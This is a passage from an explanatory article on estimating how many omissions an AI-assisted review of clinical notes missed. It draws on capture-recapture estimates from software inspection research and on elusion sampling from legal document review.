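Having one person review the same notes twice would probably make this worse. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. In displays with one conspicuous and one inconspicuous target, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

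Dividing the work causes the opposite error. If one reviewer checks only medicines and finds 12 omissions, and the other checks only symptoms and finds 10, they can't find any of the same ones. The formula then gives a meaningless estimate of 142 (13 × 11 / 1 − 1).

Fox and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough test of this kind of estimate with AI reviewers, because its answers are known. The single listing prompt flagged notes with omissions from 77 of the 112 consultations and the full procedure from 59. They report that 52 consultations were flagged by both, so the two methods together covered 84. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 87, which suggests that both methods missed only 3. If all 112 consultations supplied at least one note with an omission, both methods missed 28.

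### How the method performed on software

Software engineers have studied capture-recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They use it to decide whether a document or program needs another inspection.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. They tested six estimators in 48 situations, with 1,000 simulated inspections of each, and preferred Chapman's formula. In three of the situations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one.

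| Hard defects, out of 30 | Average share of defects the pair found | Median error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0% |
| 10 | 67% | −27% |
| 20 | 41% | −53% |

In the last row, the typical estimate was about 14 defects. The pair had found about 12, so they would have thought only 2 remained, when 18 did.

El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that the exact number matters less than the resulting decision about whether to inspect again. They asked how often the estimate correctly showed whether the inspectors had found at least 57% of the defects, the average for code inspections. With 20 hard defects, the inspectors almost always fell short, but the estimate led to the right decision in only 2% of the simulations. Across the 48 situations, it usually led to better decisions than never inspecting again, though often fewer than 70% of the decisions were correct.

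Capture-recapture estimates also performed poorly on real documents. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used inspections by software professionals at NASA of documents with 15 to 29 known defects, some of them omissions. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard for accuracy.

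For larger teams, Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. They also tried correcting the estimates using errors from past inspections, but found limits to this. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections (1995)* had reported better results from a correction based on experience.

With only two reviewers, a clinic should probably treat the estimate as a minimum. Another review is worthwhile if the estimate is high, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the notes are complete.

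### Checking a sample of what passed

Lawyers have a more direct method. In many American lawsuits, each side must give the other its relevant documents, which it often selects from a much larger collection using search terms or software. To find out what the search missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the documents it did not select. This is an *elusion test*, and the share of the sample that proves relevant is the *elusion rate*. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article from the law firm Hunton, describes a case in which the court found such a test reasonable and proportionate.

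The other side can't properly judge a test for missed documents without knowing how large it was. In a patent dispute over a portable fan worn around the neck, a court ordered the company Deal Genius to disclose how many documents it had discarded, how many of those it sampled and how many relevant ones it found. The ruling, published by FindLaw, then gave the two sides seven days to discuss further searches. The law firm Sidley reports that Deal Genius's first test was clearly inadequate.

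A clinic can do the same with the notes its review has passed. In the earlier example, the full procedure left 951 notes unflagged. Suppose a doctor picks 200 of them at random, compares each with its transcript and finds omissions in 16. The elusion rate is 16 / 200, or 8%, which suggests that about 76 of the 951 notes have an omission. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be between about 5% and 13%, or roughly 50 to 120 notes.

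The 8% is more informative alongside the number of omissions already found. If doctors have confirmed 25 omissions from the flags and about 76 remain, the procedure caught 25 of about 101, or roughly a quarter. Even with a low elusion rate, a search can miss much of the relevant material when the discarded pile is large. If 1% of 100,000 discarded documents are relevant, the search missed 1,000. This is why ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, guidance for legal document reviewers, bases the sample size on the number of documents found and discarded, the expected elusion rate and the share of relevant documents the search needs to find.

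### What a sample can rule out

Omissions can remain even when a random sample of notes contains none. The true rate is then probably below about 3 / n, with 95% confidence, where n is the number of notes sampled. A sample of 60 notes with no omissions therefore suggests a rate below about 5%, and a sample of 200 suggests a rate below about 1.5%. Among 951 unflagged notes, a rate of 1.5% would still mean about 14 omissions.

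Samples are worst at revealing rare but dangerous omissions. If 5 of the 951 notes omit a patient's drug allergy, a random sample of 200 has a 31% chance of containing none of them. A clinic that worries most about allergies would do better to check every note for them and use the sample for everything else.

EDRM's *Appendix 2*, guidance on searching legal documents, uses a simple formula for sample size, 1 divided by the square of the acceptable error. For an error of 5 percentage points, this gives 1 / 0.05², or 400 documents. The formula allows for the worst case, a rate near 50%. If the rate is only 8%, an error of 5 points would be large, but a sample of 400 would measure the rate to within about 3 points.

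Measuring the share of relevant items that a search found takes far more work. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm estimates that lawyers have to review enough documents to find about 400 relevant ones. For notes, that would mean reviewing 4,000 if 10% have an omission, or 40,000 if 1% do. Some lawyers instead approve a search if a sample about 3% as large contains no relevant documents, which would be 120 notes at the 10% rate. Dimm considers this test biased and likely to reject searches that were good enough.

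All these figures assume that whoever checks the sample finds every omission. If the doctor who found omissions in 16 of the 200 notes catches only 60% of the notes that have them, the true number is about 27, and the elusion rate is about 13% instead of 8%. The doctor may also expect few omissions because the notes have already passed one review. To measure how many the doctor misses, the clinic could add a few notes with planted omissions to the sample, then exclude those notes when it calculates the elusion rate.
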